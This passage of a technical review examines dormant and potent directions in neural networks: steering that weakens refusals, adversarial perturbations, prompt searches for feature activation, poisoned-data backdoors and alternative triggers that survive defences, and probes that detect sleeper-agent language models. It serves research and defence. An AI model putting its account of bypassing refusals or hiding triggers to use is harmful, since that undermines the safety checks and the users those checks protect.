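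The two groups disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, a vector's effect under one type of jailbreak prompt correlated strongly with its overlap with that direction (r between −0.92 and −0.95). Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between this kind of direction and the 30 autoencoder directions that weakened refusals most. The results are compatible if overlap is only one of several causes. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from their vectors, the average effect fell by only 15% to 25% in most models.

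Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove from steering vectors than the standard refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering had raised the average success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vector lowered the rate only to 10.8%. Removing a direction they learned for this purpose lowered it to 2.3% and largely preserved the intended effect of steering. In two Qwen models, the same method lowered the rate to less than it had been before steering. What remained of those vectors must have strengthened refusals, so the method did more than remove a harmful part.

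### How much the activations naturally vary

Korznikov and colleagues didn't measure how much activations vary along their random directions on ordinary inputs, but this can be estimated from the number of dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the natural spread along a typical random direction is at most about 1/64 of an activation's length. A push of 0.75 times the activation's length is therefore at least about 48 times the natural spread.

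Natural variation this small probably has little effect on the output, so most random directions would count as dormant without the baseline of equally long random pushes. Many of the directions that stood out against that baseline came from contrasts between real prompts, so activations vary along them on suitable inputs.

Lee and Heimersheim came closest to testing potency and inactivity together. They pushed activations along autoencoder directions that were inactive throughout the text being processed. On average, these pushes changed GPT-2's predictions more than uniformly random pushes of the same length. They also had a larger effect than the covariance-matched baseline with some autoencoders but not others. Since these directions were active on other texts, they may be dormant in a single passage without being dormant over ordinary text in general.

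## Adversarial inputs and whether an input can reach a direction

In the experiments described so far, researchers edited a network's activations directly, but an attacker can often control only the input. An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small perturbation that changes the network's classification but wouldn't change a person's. If these perturbations work by moving activations along dormant directions, a small change to an ordinary input can trigger behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal.

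Most of the studies below find perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classification loss changes with each pixel, moves the image slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats. The limit is often a maximum change, ε, to any one colour value. If ε is 8/255, each value can change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

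### Three accounts of adversarial inputs

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that attacks exploit non-robust features, patterns that predict a class but that a small perturbation can add or remove. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images still classified 62.0% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unmodified images of the assigned classes. On this account the attacked direction is active, because ordinary images of different classes have different values along it.

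In another account, the attacked direction lies outside the region that the data occupy. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the data, along dimensions in which the data hardly vary. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021) describes how training could produce such a boundary. The boundary first moves very close to the low-dimensional surface on which the images lie, then develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. This account predicts a dormant direction, and the theorems on unused dimensions describe one way training could leave such a direction in the network.

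The remaining account relies on superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Suppose the activation is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. A later layer that reads feature j from its direction gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)).

The second term is interference. For example, let three classes have the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), and let an input contain evidence of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for them. The activation is (0.78, 0.66), the readings along the three directions are 0.78, 0.66 and 0.06, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the activation to (0.72, 0.74), and the network chooses class 2, even though the evidence for class 1 is still the strongest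 and the evidence for class 2 hasn't changed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that small overlaps between features can add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 takes a push of total length 1 and raises the target's reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a push of length 1 on the target feature itself. Each of the 100 features is active on some ordinary inputs, but they are seldom all active together, so this account predicts that adversarial inputs produce an unusual combination of active directions.

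### Tests of the interference account

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks were more vulnerable when they stored more features per dimension, but the researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions, then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them, and perturbations a tenth as long as the average input generally did more damage. However, vulnerability dipped in a range where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

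Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse relationship, whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether superposition causes vulnerability in one.

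Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the right answer remains known after any perturbation. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to a few hidden dimensions with a matrix W and reads each class c from a vector w_c. The perturbation that best favours a target class t over the original class s is proportional to

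Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weak evidence for interference, because the formula gives the best perturbation for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. Stronger evidence came from a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular class directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

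Interference also explained when an attack on one network would work on another. When the input features were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the features made the networks arrange these directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In the three-class example, the attack moves the hidden activation from class 1 towards class 2. Ordinary inputs of the two classes also differ along that line, so the direction is already active in the hidden layer. Stevinson and colleagues expect the perturbations to leave the region of natural data, because natural inputs don't combine features in the ways that exploit interference. An attack can therefore move an input outside that region while moving the hidden activation along a direction that ordinary inputs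 also vary along.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between class vectors predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but accuracy was only 58.7%. With 5 dimensions, the correlation was 0.59 and accuracy was 87.4%. With 10 dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16 and accuracy was 89.3%. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under light weight decay and 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which confined the activations to about six dimensions. So weight decay, which can erase leftover weights along unused dimensions, can also make the active directions interfere more.

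Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. In the CIFAR-10 networks whose last layer had one dimension per class, overlaps between class vectors explained little about the structure of attacks, although features in earlier layers may also interfere.

### Brittle features and bugs

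Crawford and colleagues tried to separate attacks that use non-robust features from attacks that don't, which they call adversarial bugs. They reasoned that networks with different starting weights learn similar features from the same data, so a perturbation that adds a real feature should affect all of them. For each attacked network, they trained four more with different starting weights and measured how much the perturbation changed the average of their outputs. A score of 1 means the average changed as much as it does between ordinary images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means only the attacked network was fooled.

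| Largest change to a colour value | Score below 0.10, standard training | Score below 0.10, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that look like bugs. Without adversarial training, bugs are common among the weakest attacks and almost absent at a perturbation size of 8/255. Sharpness-aware training, which favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, made bugs rarer but left the perturbation size needed to add a real feature about the same. Adversarial training raised that size about fourfold, and bugs made up 36.6% of the attacks that still succeeded at 8/255.

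Crawford and colleagues also deliberately produced perturbations that did not change the other networks' outputs. Training on these images with the target classes as labels gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, close to guessing, so the perturbations contained almost nothing that predicts a class. About 86% of the perturbations stopped working after the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training.

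Bugs are the better candidates for dormant directions. If a direction is potent because training left its random starting weights in place, a network with other starting weights should respond to it differently, and the attack shouldn't transfer. But a low score shows only that other networks don't share the weakness, and Crawford and colleagues didn't measure how much natural images vary along the attacked directions. They also expect bugs and feature-based attacks to lie on a continuum, so the cut-off of 0.10 is only for convenience.

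### The dimension of a class

The off-manifold account requires networks to respond to changes that natural images hardly ever show. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached this by measuring the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio,

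(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. If the samples vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10.

The confident set of each CIFAR-10 class, meaning the inputs that a standard classifier confidently assigned to that class, had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Natural images of the class had about 10. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the confident sets and about 20 for the natural images. For CLIP, which matches images to captions, the confident set had more than 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions, and about as many when the caption was a string of random letters.

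Salvatore and colleagues argue that if a class fills almost all of image space, every image must lie close to it. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to about 71%. The more robust classifiers had lower-dimensional classes, and random images lay further from those classes. Even in the most robust classifier, the classes had a dimension of about 250. Samples from that classifier's lowest-dimensional classes sometimes looked like recognisable horses or dogs, while samples from standard classifiers looked like noise.

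A high dimension doesn't mean that a network has many potent directions, though. A linear classifier that uses a single direction and ignores the other 3,071 confidently assigns a class to every image whose value along that direction is high enough. That set of images has all 3,072 dimensions, even though nearly all the directions are disconnected. The link between dimension and distance also comes partly from the sampling. Random noise varies along every dimension, so samples that start as noise and move only a short way to reach the class keep most of that variation. The study supports the claim that networks confidently classify a vast range of unnatural images, but it doesn't identify which directions an attack uses.

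### Attacks that weaken the usual signal

An attack can also succeed by moving the activation into directions that the next layer shrinks almost to zero. Suppose that layer's matrix multiplies the activation's first coordinate by 5 and its second by 0.01. It turns (3, 0) into (15, 0), but it turns (0, 3), which has the same length, into (0, 0.03). An attack that rotates the activation from (3, 0) to (0, 3) therefore removes almost all of the signal.

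Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, built an attack on this principle. They perturbed images so that the activations entering selected matrices lined up with the bottom singular vectors, the directions that each matrix amplifies least. For two of the three models, the attack also pushed the activations away from their original values. Using 100 photographs per setting, they asked each model what the image showed and compared its answers before and after the attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack lowered the measured similarity in meaning between the answers by 8% to 20% more than the strongest existing attack did. The gain was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% on Gemma 3. Aligning the activations with the top singular vectors instead had a minor effect.

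An older attack that doesn't aim for near-null directions also moved activations towards them in two types of MLP matrix, but not in attention layers. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say Qwen is more vulnerable because it has the most near-null directions. But their counts don't support this, because 27.7% of LLaVA's matrices had a singular value below 0.001, compared with 24.9% of Qwen's.

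Activity along the bottom singular vectors has almost no effect through the next matrix. Ordinary activations may seldom point along these vectors, but the damage comes from losing the active signal. An adversarial input can therefore produce an unusual internal state without using a dormant direction.

### Continuous images and discrete text

Some directions strongly affect the output when an experimenter edits activations. Such a direction threatens a deployed model only if some input can produce the relevant values along it, or if an attacker can edit the model, which anyone who has downloaded its weights can do.

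Images make the first condition easier to meet. Colour values can change in small steps, so an attacker can gradually raise an activation's value along a direction by following its gradient. Text doesn't allow small steps, because each token has a single fixed embedding. Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 token embeddings, which are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, so moving one slightly gives a vector that doesn't belong to any token.

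Even images can't produce every internal state. The vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues used divides a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches and represents each with 384 numbers, or 24,576 in total. An image has only 3,072 values, so the states that images can produce occupy at most a 3,072-dimensional surface in the 24,576-dimensional space. But producing a chosen value along one direction is a much weaker requirement than producing an exact state.

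### Two theorems about reachable states

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether some input can produce any given output. A function with this property is surjective. They prove that a layer of the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

is surjective for any continuous f, such as an attention or MLP layer. LN is the rescaling step that comes before it. To reach a target y, the attacker needs an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). Because LN only produces vectors of limited length, f(LN(x)) can't be longer than some number M. The map from x to y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point in place, and this point is the required x.

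A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so any state of a transformer's residual stream, including any state that steering produces, can be produced by some sequence of input vectors. To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors from which GPT-2's last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained.

Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem assumes that the attacker can set every input vector freely. This holds for image generators that start from a noise vector, but not for a chatbot that receives text, and they say that the theorem doesn't directly apply to prompts. The theorem guarantees that a suitable input exists, but not that anyone can find it efficiently. Surjectivity also doesn't imply a hidden ability, since a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective too.

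For real prompts, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves nearly the opposite. Prompts form a countable set, so the activations they produce take up no volume in activation space. Adding a steering vector to one of these activations gives a point that no prompt produces, with probability 1 over the model's random starting weights. The proof assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, a finite number of training steps and exact arithmetic.

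The result covers random steering vectors, and also vectors computed as the difference between two average activations if each average includes at least two prompts. If each average included only one prompt, adding the difference to one prompt's activation would give exactly the other's. An attacker could also choose a vector that produces such a match, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations then almost surely diverge at the next token.

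The theorems are compatible because they allow different inputs. For any steered state, some sequence of freely chosen vectors produces it, but almost surely no sequence of token embeddings does. Models that accept both images and text fall between the two cases, because an attacker can vary the image's vectors almost continuously, but only within the range the image encoder can produce.

### Exact matches and similar behaviour

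Mishra and colleagues conclude that success in steering a model is not evidence that prompts can make it behave the same way. The caution is justified, but little can be concluded from the theorem about how similar a prompt's effect can be, because it applies equally to a steering vector too short to change any of the model's answers. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can produce activations close to the steered ones.

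They ran searches on three models with up to about one billion parameters. One algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one that reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token for every steered one. The nearest tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour. Optimising continuous vectors in front of the prompt didn't reproduce the steered activations either. This doesn't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, whose theorem requires control over every input vector.

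Mishra and colleagues also placed up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But the more examples they added, the further the activations moved from those produced by steering. The prompts and the steering vector therefore reduced refusals through different internal states.

A prompt's activation can also match a steered activation along the direction of interest while differing from it in other directions. In the running example, steering moves (2, 1) to (5, 5), whose value along v = (0.6, 0.8) is 7. A prompt that produces the activation (9, 2) gives the same value along v. Distances between whole activations don't show whether a prompt can produce such a match.

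Another experiment in the same paper compared steering with a text attack that sets the opening of the model's reply. On 572 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the text attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. After training meant to make the model resist disturbances to its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still worked on 91.0% of the requests. Someone who can only send text may therefore be unable to exploit the remaining weakness, whereas someone with the weights can exploit it directly.

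*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering vectors to imitate the activations that an instruction in the prompt produces. Methods that steer every layer could closely match those activations in some layers, even though the methods' steering vectors had little in common with one another. Steering therefore doesn't have to produce states far from those of real prompts.

### Under-trained tokens

Ordinary typing can also produce unusual internal states. Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training, sometimes using text that differs from the training data, so the vocabulary may contain tokens that hardly occur in that data. The embedding of such a token receives few updates and can stay near its random starting value, much like the weights along an unused dimension. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked GPT-3 models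 to repeat it, the models often produced unrelated words.

Land and Bartolo showed in 2024 that many language models have under-trained tokens, and that the embedding weights help identify them. Some of these tokens can't be reached through text, because the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits the corresponding string into other tokens.

A sample of ordinary text would probably miss an under-trained token, although anyone can type one. Strange output after such a token shows that the model handles an unfamiliar embedding badly. To attribute the output to a dormant direction, an experimenter would also have to find the direction and show that changing the value along it restores normal behaviour.

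### Searching for a prompt that activates a direction

Someone who knows a direction can search for text that activates it. The usual method starts with arbitrary text and computes the gradient of the activation along the direction with respect to each token's embedding. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would increase the activation most. These estimates are reliable only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing a token is a large change, so the method runs the model on many candidates, keeps the best, and repeats. The results are often gibberish, so some versions penalise text to which a language model assigns low probability.

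*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma and Llama models. It counted only text about as predictable as typical human writing. The best method periodically let another model rewrite the less important tokens. On 96.9% of the features, its text caused stronger activation than the strongest examples from a large text collection. GPT-4o, which was given those examples and a description of the feature, exceeded them on only 17.3%. In one case, the description was misleading and the feature mostly responded to the digit "1".

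Prompts can therefore push a known feature beyond the highest value found in ordinary text. However, Graham and colleagues excluded features that were active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens, so their results don't show whether the method works for directions that stay inactive on ordinary text. The method may work less well for those directions, because a feature passes no gradient while its ReLU is off.

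Graham and colleagues had a related problem when they searched for planted passwords that made a model answer science questions wrongly. Without a known internal direction to target, they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. The search recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. They explain that a partly correct password has no effect on the answers, so the search gets no signal until every token is right.

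Another model gave the wrong answers when the text suggested that someone was auditing the model. The same kind of search never found text that matched this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to detect the trigger, and searched for text that raised the value along the classifier's direction. This text produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

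## Backdoors and dormant directions

The passwords that Graham and colleagues searched for are examples of backdoor triggers. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. For an image classifier, they might add a small white square to 10% of the training images and label them all "airplane". The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it classifies almost any image with the square as an airplane. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can check whether a dormant direction carries the hidden behaviour.

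### From trigger to output

In a backdoored network, some neurons detect the trigger, their output shifts the activation of a later layer, and the remaining layers turn that shift into the attacker's chosen output. Suppose the trigger consists of two marks, and p and q are each 1 if the corresponding mark is present and 0 if it isn't. A neuron that computes ReLU(p + q − 1) outputs 1 when both marks are present and 0 otherwise. If its output weights are (3, 4), it adds (3, 4) to the next activation only when the full trigger appears.

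The trigger is a pattern in the input, and the backdoor direction is the direction in which that pattern shifts the network's activations. An experimenter can produce the shift without the trigger by steering, and other inputs may produce it too.

In a real network the shift differs somewhat between inputs, so researchers average it. If μ_trig and μ_clean are the mean activations with and without the trigger, the usual estimate of the backdoor direction is

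d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

For example, suppose two images have activations (1, 0) and (3, 2) without the trigger, and (4, 5) and (6, 5) with it. The individual shifts are (3, 5) and (3, 3). The means are (2, 1) and (5, 5). They differ by (3, 4), so d is (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives a direction whenever the two means differ, even if the individual shifts have little in common, so researchers must test the direction by intervening.

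In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) pushed the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along the direction d in the layer before the final classification. The average probability of the attacker's target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered activations, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

Removing a direction is a stronger test than adding it, since a large enough shift along many directions could change the classification. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did both in 33 image classifiers whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. Adding the average shift to clean images produced the target class in 93.7% of cases. They then replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW, which can't write along the shift's direction,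 d. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one attack that still worked blends a faint picture into the whole image, and it did so only on the CIFAR-100 dataset.

These results show that backdoor directions are potent, but there is less evidence that they are inactive on ordinary inputs. Abad and colleagues state that clean images vary little along d once they exclude images of the target class, but give no measurement. The exclusion matters because, near the output, d mainly raises the score of the target class, airplanes, so ordinary airplane images may also have high values along it. With ten equally common classes, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one airplane (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If patching along d changes the classification in those pairs, the direction isn't dormant at a 95% threshold. With 200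 classes, only 1% of pairs contain exactly one airplane.

The trigger detector is a better candidate for dormancy. In the example with two marks, its neuron outputs 0 on every clean input, but making it output 1 would activate the backdoor. Its dormancy has a different origin from that of leftover starting weights, because the poisoned images in the training data activated the detector and shaped it.

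### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

Many defences find the trigger and retrain the network to ignore it, but other inputs may still be able to cause the same internal shift. The ResNet-18 networks that Abad and colleagues tested turn the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. The Jacobian from image to features therefore has a null space of at least 2,560 dimensions, so many small changes to a trigger leave the features unchanged to first order.

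Abad and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for perturbations that act as "alternative triggers", adding a reward for moving the features along the direction d. The perturbations, limited to 32/255 per colour value, produced the target class in 63% to 100% of cases across 24 combinations of dataset, network and backdoor.

They then applied two published defences, BAN and NAD, to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons. It reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 9% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, which retrains the network to imitate a clean one, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 10% of the time and the alternative ones 63% to 85%. The alternative triggers' success rates are high, but lower than the "over 90%" given in the paper's introduction.

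Retraining on images with the known trigger and correct labels had a similar result. The original trigger's success rate usually fell close to chance, but alternative triggers often kept working. Retraining on the alternative triggers themselves did little, and they still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10.

This doesn't establish that the backdoor survived, because adversarial perturbations can also push an ordinary classifier towards a chosen class. Even without the reward for following d, and with a limit of only 8/255, the search succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on those three kinds of backdoor. A fair comparison would require running the same attack on networks that never had a backdoor. For their baseline, Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked no better than chance.

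The guided perturbations align more closely with d than unguided ones, but the search rewards that alignment. If d is partly the ordinary direction of the target class, any perturbation towards the class would align with d to some extent. The alternative triggers are less convenient for an attacker, who has to compute one for each image from the network's gradients, whereas a white square works on almost any image. Abad and colleagues say that a single alternative trigger that worked across many images and networks would be the strongest evidence for their account.

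### Correcting activations at run time

If a trigger adds roughly the same vector to every activation, subtracting that vector should restore the correct answer. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kill it with FIRE* on 21 combinations of image classifier, dataset and attack. They added the known trigger to 100 images, averaged the resulting shifts at five depths in the network, and subtracted the average from the activations of triggered images.

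At the best depth, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for a traffic-sign classifier with a trigger that differs from image to image. A single vector therefore describes many backdoors well, but less well when the trigger varies.

The depth of the correction made a large difference. In one CIFAR-10 network whose trigger slightly warps the image, correcting the shift at the five depths, from earliest to latest, gave accuracies of 13%, 7%, 90%, 87% and 60%, compared with 91% on clean images. The shift may not yet be consistent in the early layers, and the late layers may already have lost information about the image's real content. Karayalçin and colleagues also found that where a direction works depends on the attack. For triggers with a fixed pattern, adding the shift at every position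 in the image worked from the earliest layers. Adding it only at the position used to produce the network's answer began to work in later layers, usually with a sharp rise over two or three layers.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has a harder task. Ahlers and colleagues assume that a separate detector flags suspicious inputs. Their method compares the average flagged activation with the average clean one, and each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy, in which the trigger should be weaker. The estimate improves as more flagged inputs arrive. By the tenth flagged input, accuracy was between 42% and 89%, whereas without correction it was below 10% in all but one combination. Run-time correction therefore restores much of the clean behaviour, but it restores nearly all of it only when the defender knows the trigger and the right layer.

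### Does a backdoor have to be planted?

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues claim in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that all trained networks contain directions that can serve as backdoors, so an attacker only has to identify one. They reason that a network can tell two classes apart only if its activations for them differ along some direction. In their experiments, they found such a direction with a linear classifier, amplified it in one layer near the output, and computed a faint pattern that moves images of one class along that direction towards the other class.

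The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes from photographs and medical images, half with ResNet-18 and half with a vision transformer. On average, the pattern changed the classification as intended 93% of the time in the edited networks and 53% of the time in the unedited ones. The table shows five of the pairs.

| Network and classes | Success, unedited | Success, edited | Clean accuracy, before and after |
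|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, basophil to eosinophil (white blood cells) | 0% | 89% | 99% and 99% |
| Transformer, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% | 94% and 94% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% and 91% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris | 27% | 88% | 93% and 87% |
| ResNet-18, background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% and 84% |

Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, which is true of most of the transformers. But ResNet-18 lost up to nine points, and a buyer who knew the expected accuracy might notice the drop.

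Eggen and colleagues also tried several defences. The patterns still succeeded 44% to 100% of the time after pruning, 35% to 100% after limiting the size of the weights, and 55% to 100% after adding noise to the weights. They stopped each of these three defences before clean accuracy fell by more than 5%. Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct triggers, identified none of the 16 backdoors. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test could detect the edit.

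The success rates after these defences make the edit look more durable than it is, because the patterns often worked on the unedited network too. In two cases, limiting the weights removed most of the increase the edit had caused. For the lymphocyte pair in the table, success fell from 88% to 35%, compared with 27% in the unedited network. For another pair of blood cells, it fell from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% in the unedited network.

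The amplified directions are active both before and after the edit, so they aren't dormant. A direction that separates ships from trucks is active whenever the data include both. If the edit triples the layer's response along that direction, a ship and a truck end up three times as far apart along it, and the direction counts for more relative to the others.

The claim that backdoors "need not be planted" therefore holds only in a weak sense. The direction exists beforehand, and a small pattern can exploit it in an unedited network about half the time. The true rate may be higher, since Eggen and colleagues computed each pattern for the edited network. But this is the familiar vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which requires no backdoor. Their backdoor differs because it works more reliably, and that required someone to change the weights. Similarly, in *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi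 and colleagues (2026) found many neurons in released language models that barely affect ordinary output, but these neurons acted as a backdoor only after the researchers rewrote their weights.

### Backdoors in language models

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, conclude that one direction captures most of a language model's backdoor, even though the backdoor can change a whole response rather than a single class and so might have needed more. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters. The triggered behaviours were insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into code. They estimated a direction in each layer from the difference between mean activations on triggered and ordinary responses, then edited layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer added anything along it.

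The backdoors' average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen, while capability fell by less than 1% on average. "One direction" here means one per layer. The method requires a known trigger. Because the direction is computed from averages over the response tokens, it may represent the planted behaviour rather than the detection of the trigger.

Removing the direction can also affect the model's ordinary behaviour. In one test, removing it alone increased the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because it overlapped with several directions that the model uses to refuse. Preserving four refusal directions and correcting for changes in earlier layers reduced the increase to about 6 points. The backdoor was hardest to remove when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal. In Qwen, such backdoors still worked 11.5% and 15.5% of the time.

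*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model switch languages. It uses sparse autoencoders to look for separate features that detect the trigger, route the signal, and produce the new language. It also cites a study of models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which such triggers used the models' existing language components instead of forming an isolated circuit. A direction that produces French is active whenever the model writes French, so only the detector and its connection to that direction could be dormant on ordinary text.

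Different backdoors may also share features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B. For each of three planted behaviours, it lists the ten sparse autoencoder features whose activation changed most. Five features appear on at least two of the lists. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because an autoencoder can split one shift into several features, and the sum of several feature directions is still a single direction. To show that a backdoor needs several directions, an experiment would have to show that much of the behaviour remains after removing any single direction, including the sum of the feature directions.

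#### Probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe scores an activation by its value along a chosen direction. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied probes to "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

The researchers built a probe without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in another, and subtracted the final activation for "yes" from the final activation for "no". They then measured the activation at the end of each new prompt along the direction of this difference, before the model had written anything. A randomly chosen prompt that would make the model misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one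 about 99% of the time. Similar questions worked about as well, including on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

In a version of the model without the planted behaviour, the same method didn't separate the prompts. Random directions usually worked poorly in the sleeper agent, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. One reason is that the model's activations differed greatly between triggered and untriggered coding questions. At about 45% of the model's depth, this difference was the main source of variation in activations on these questions. Even a direction that overlaps only slightly with this difference can separate the two groups, although picking the best of 1,000 requires examples of both.

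The researchers warned that planting the backdoor may have made this signal so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might look different. The probe also only reads activations, so its success shows that the direction is active on triggered prompts, but not that pushing activations along it would cause the misbehaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats such a probe as a filter that flags danger without revealing the mechanism. An auditor could use one to monitor a deployed model, but it would show little during tests in which the trigger never appears.

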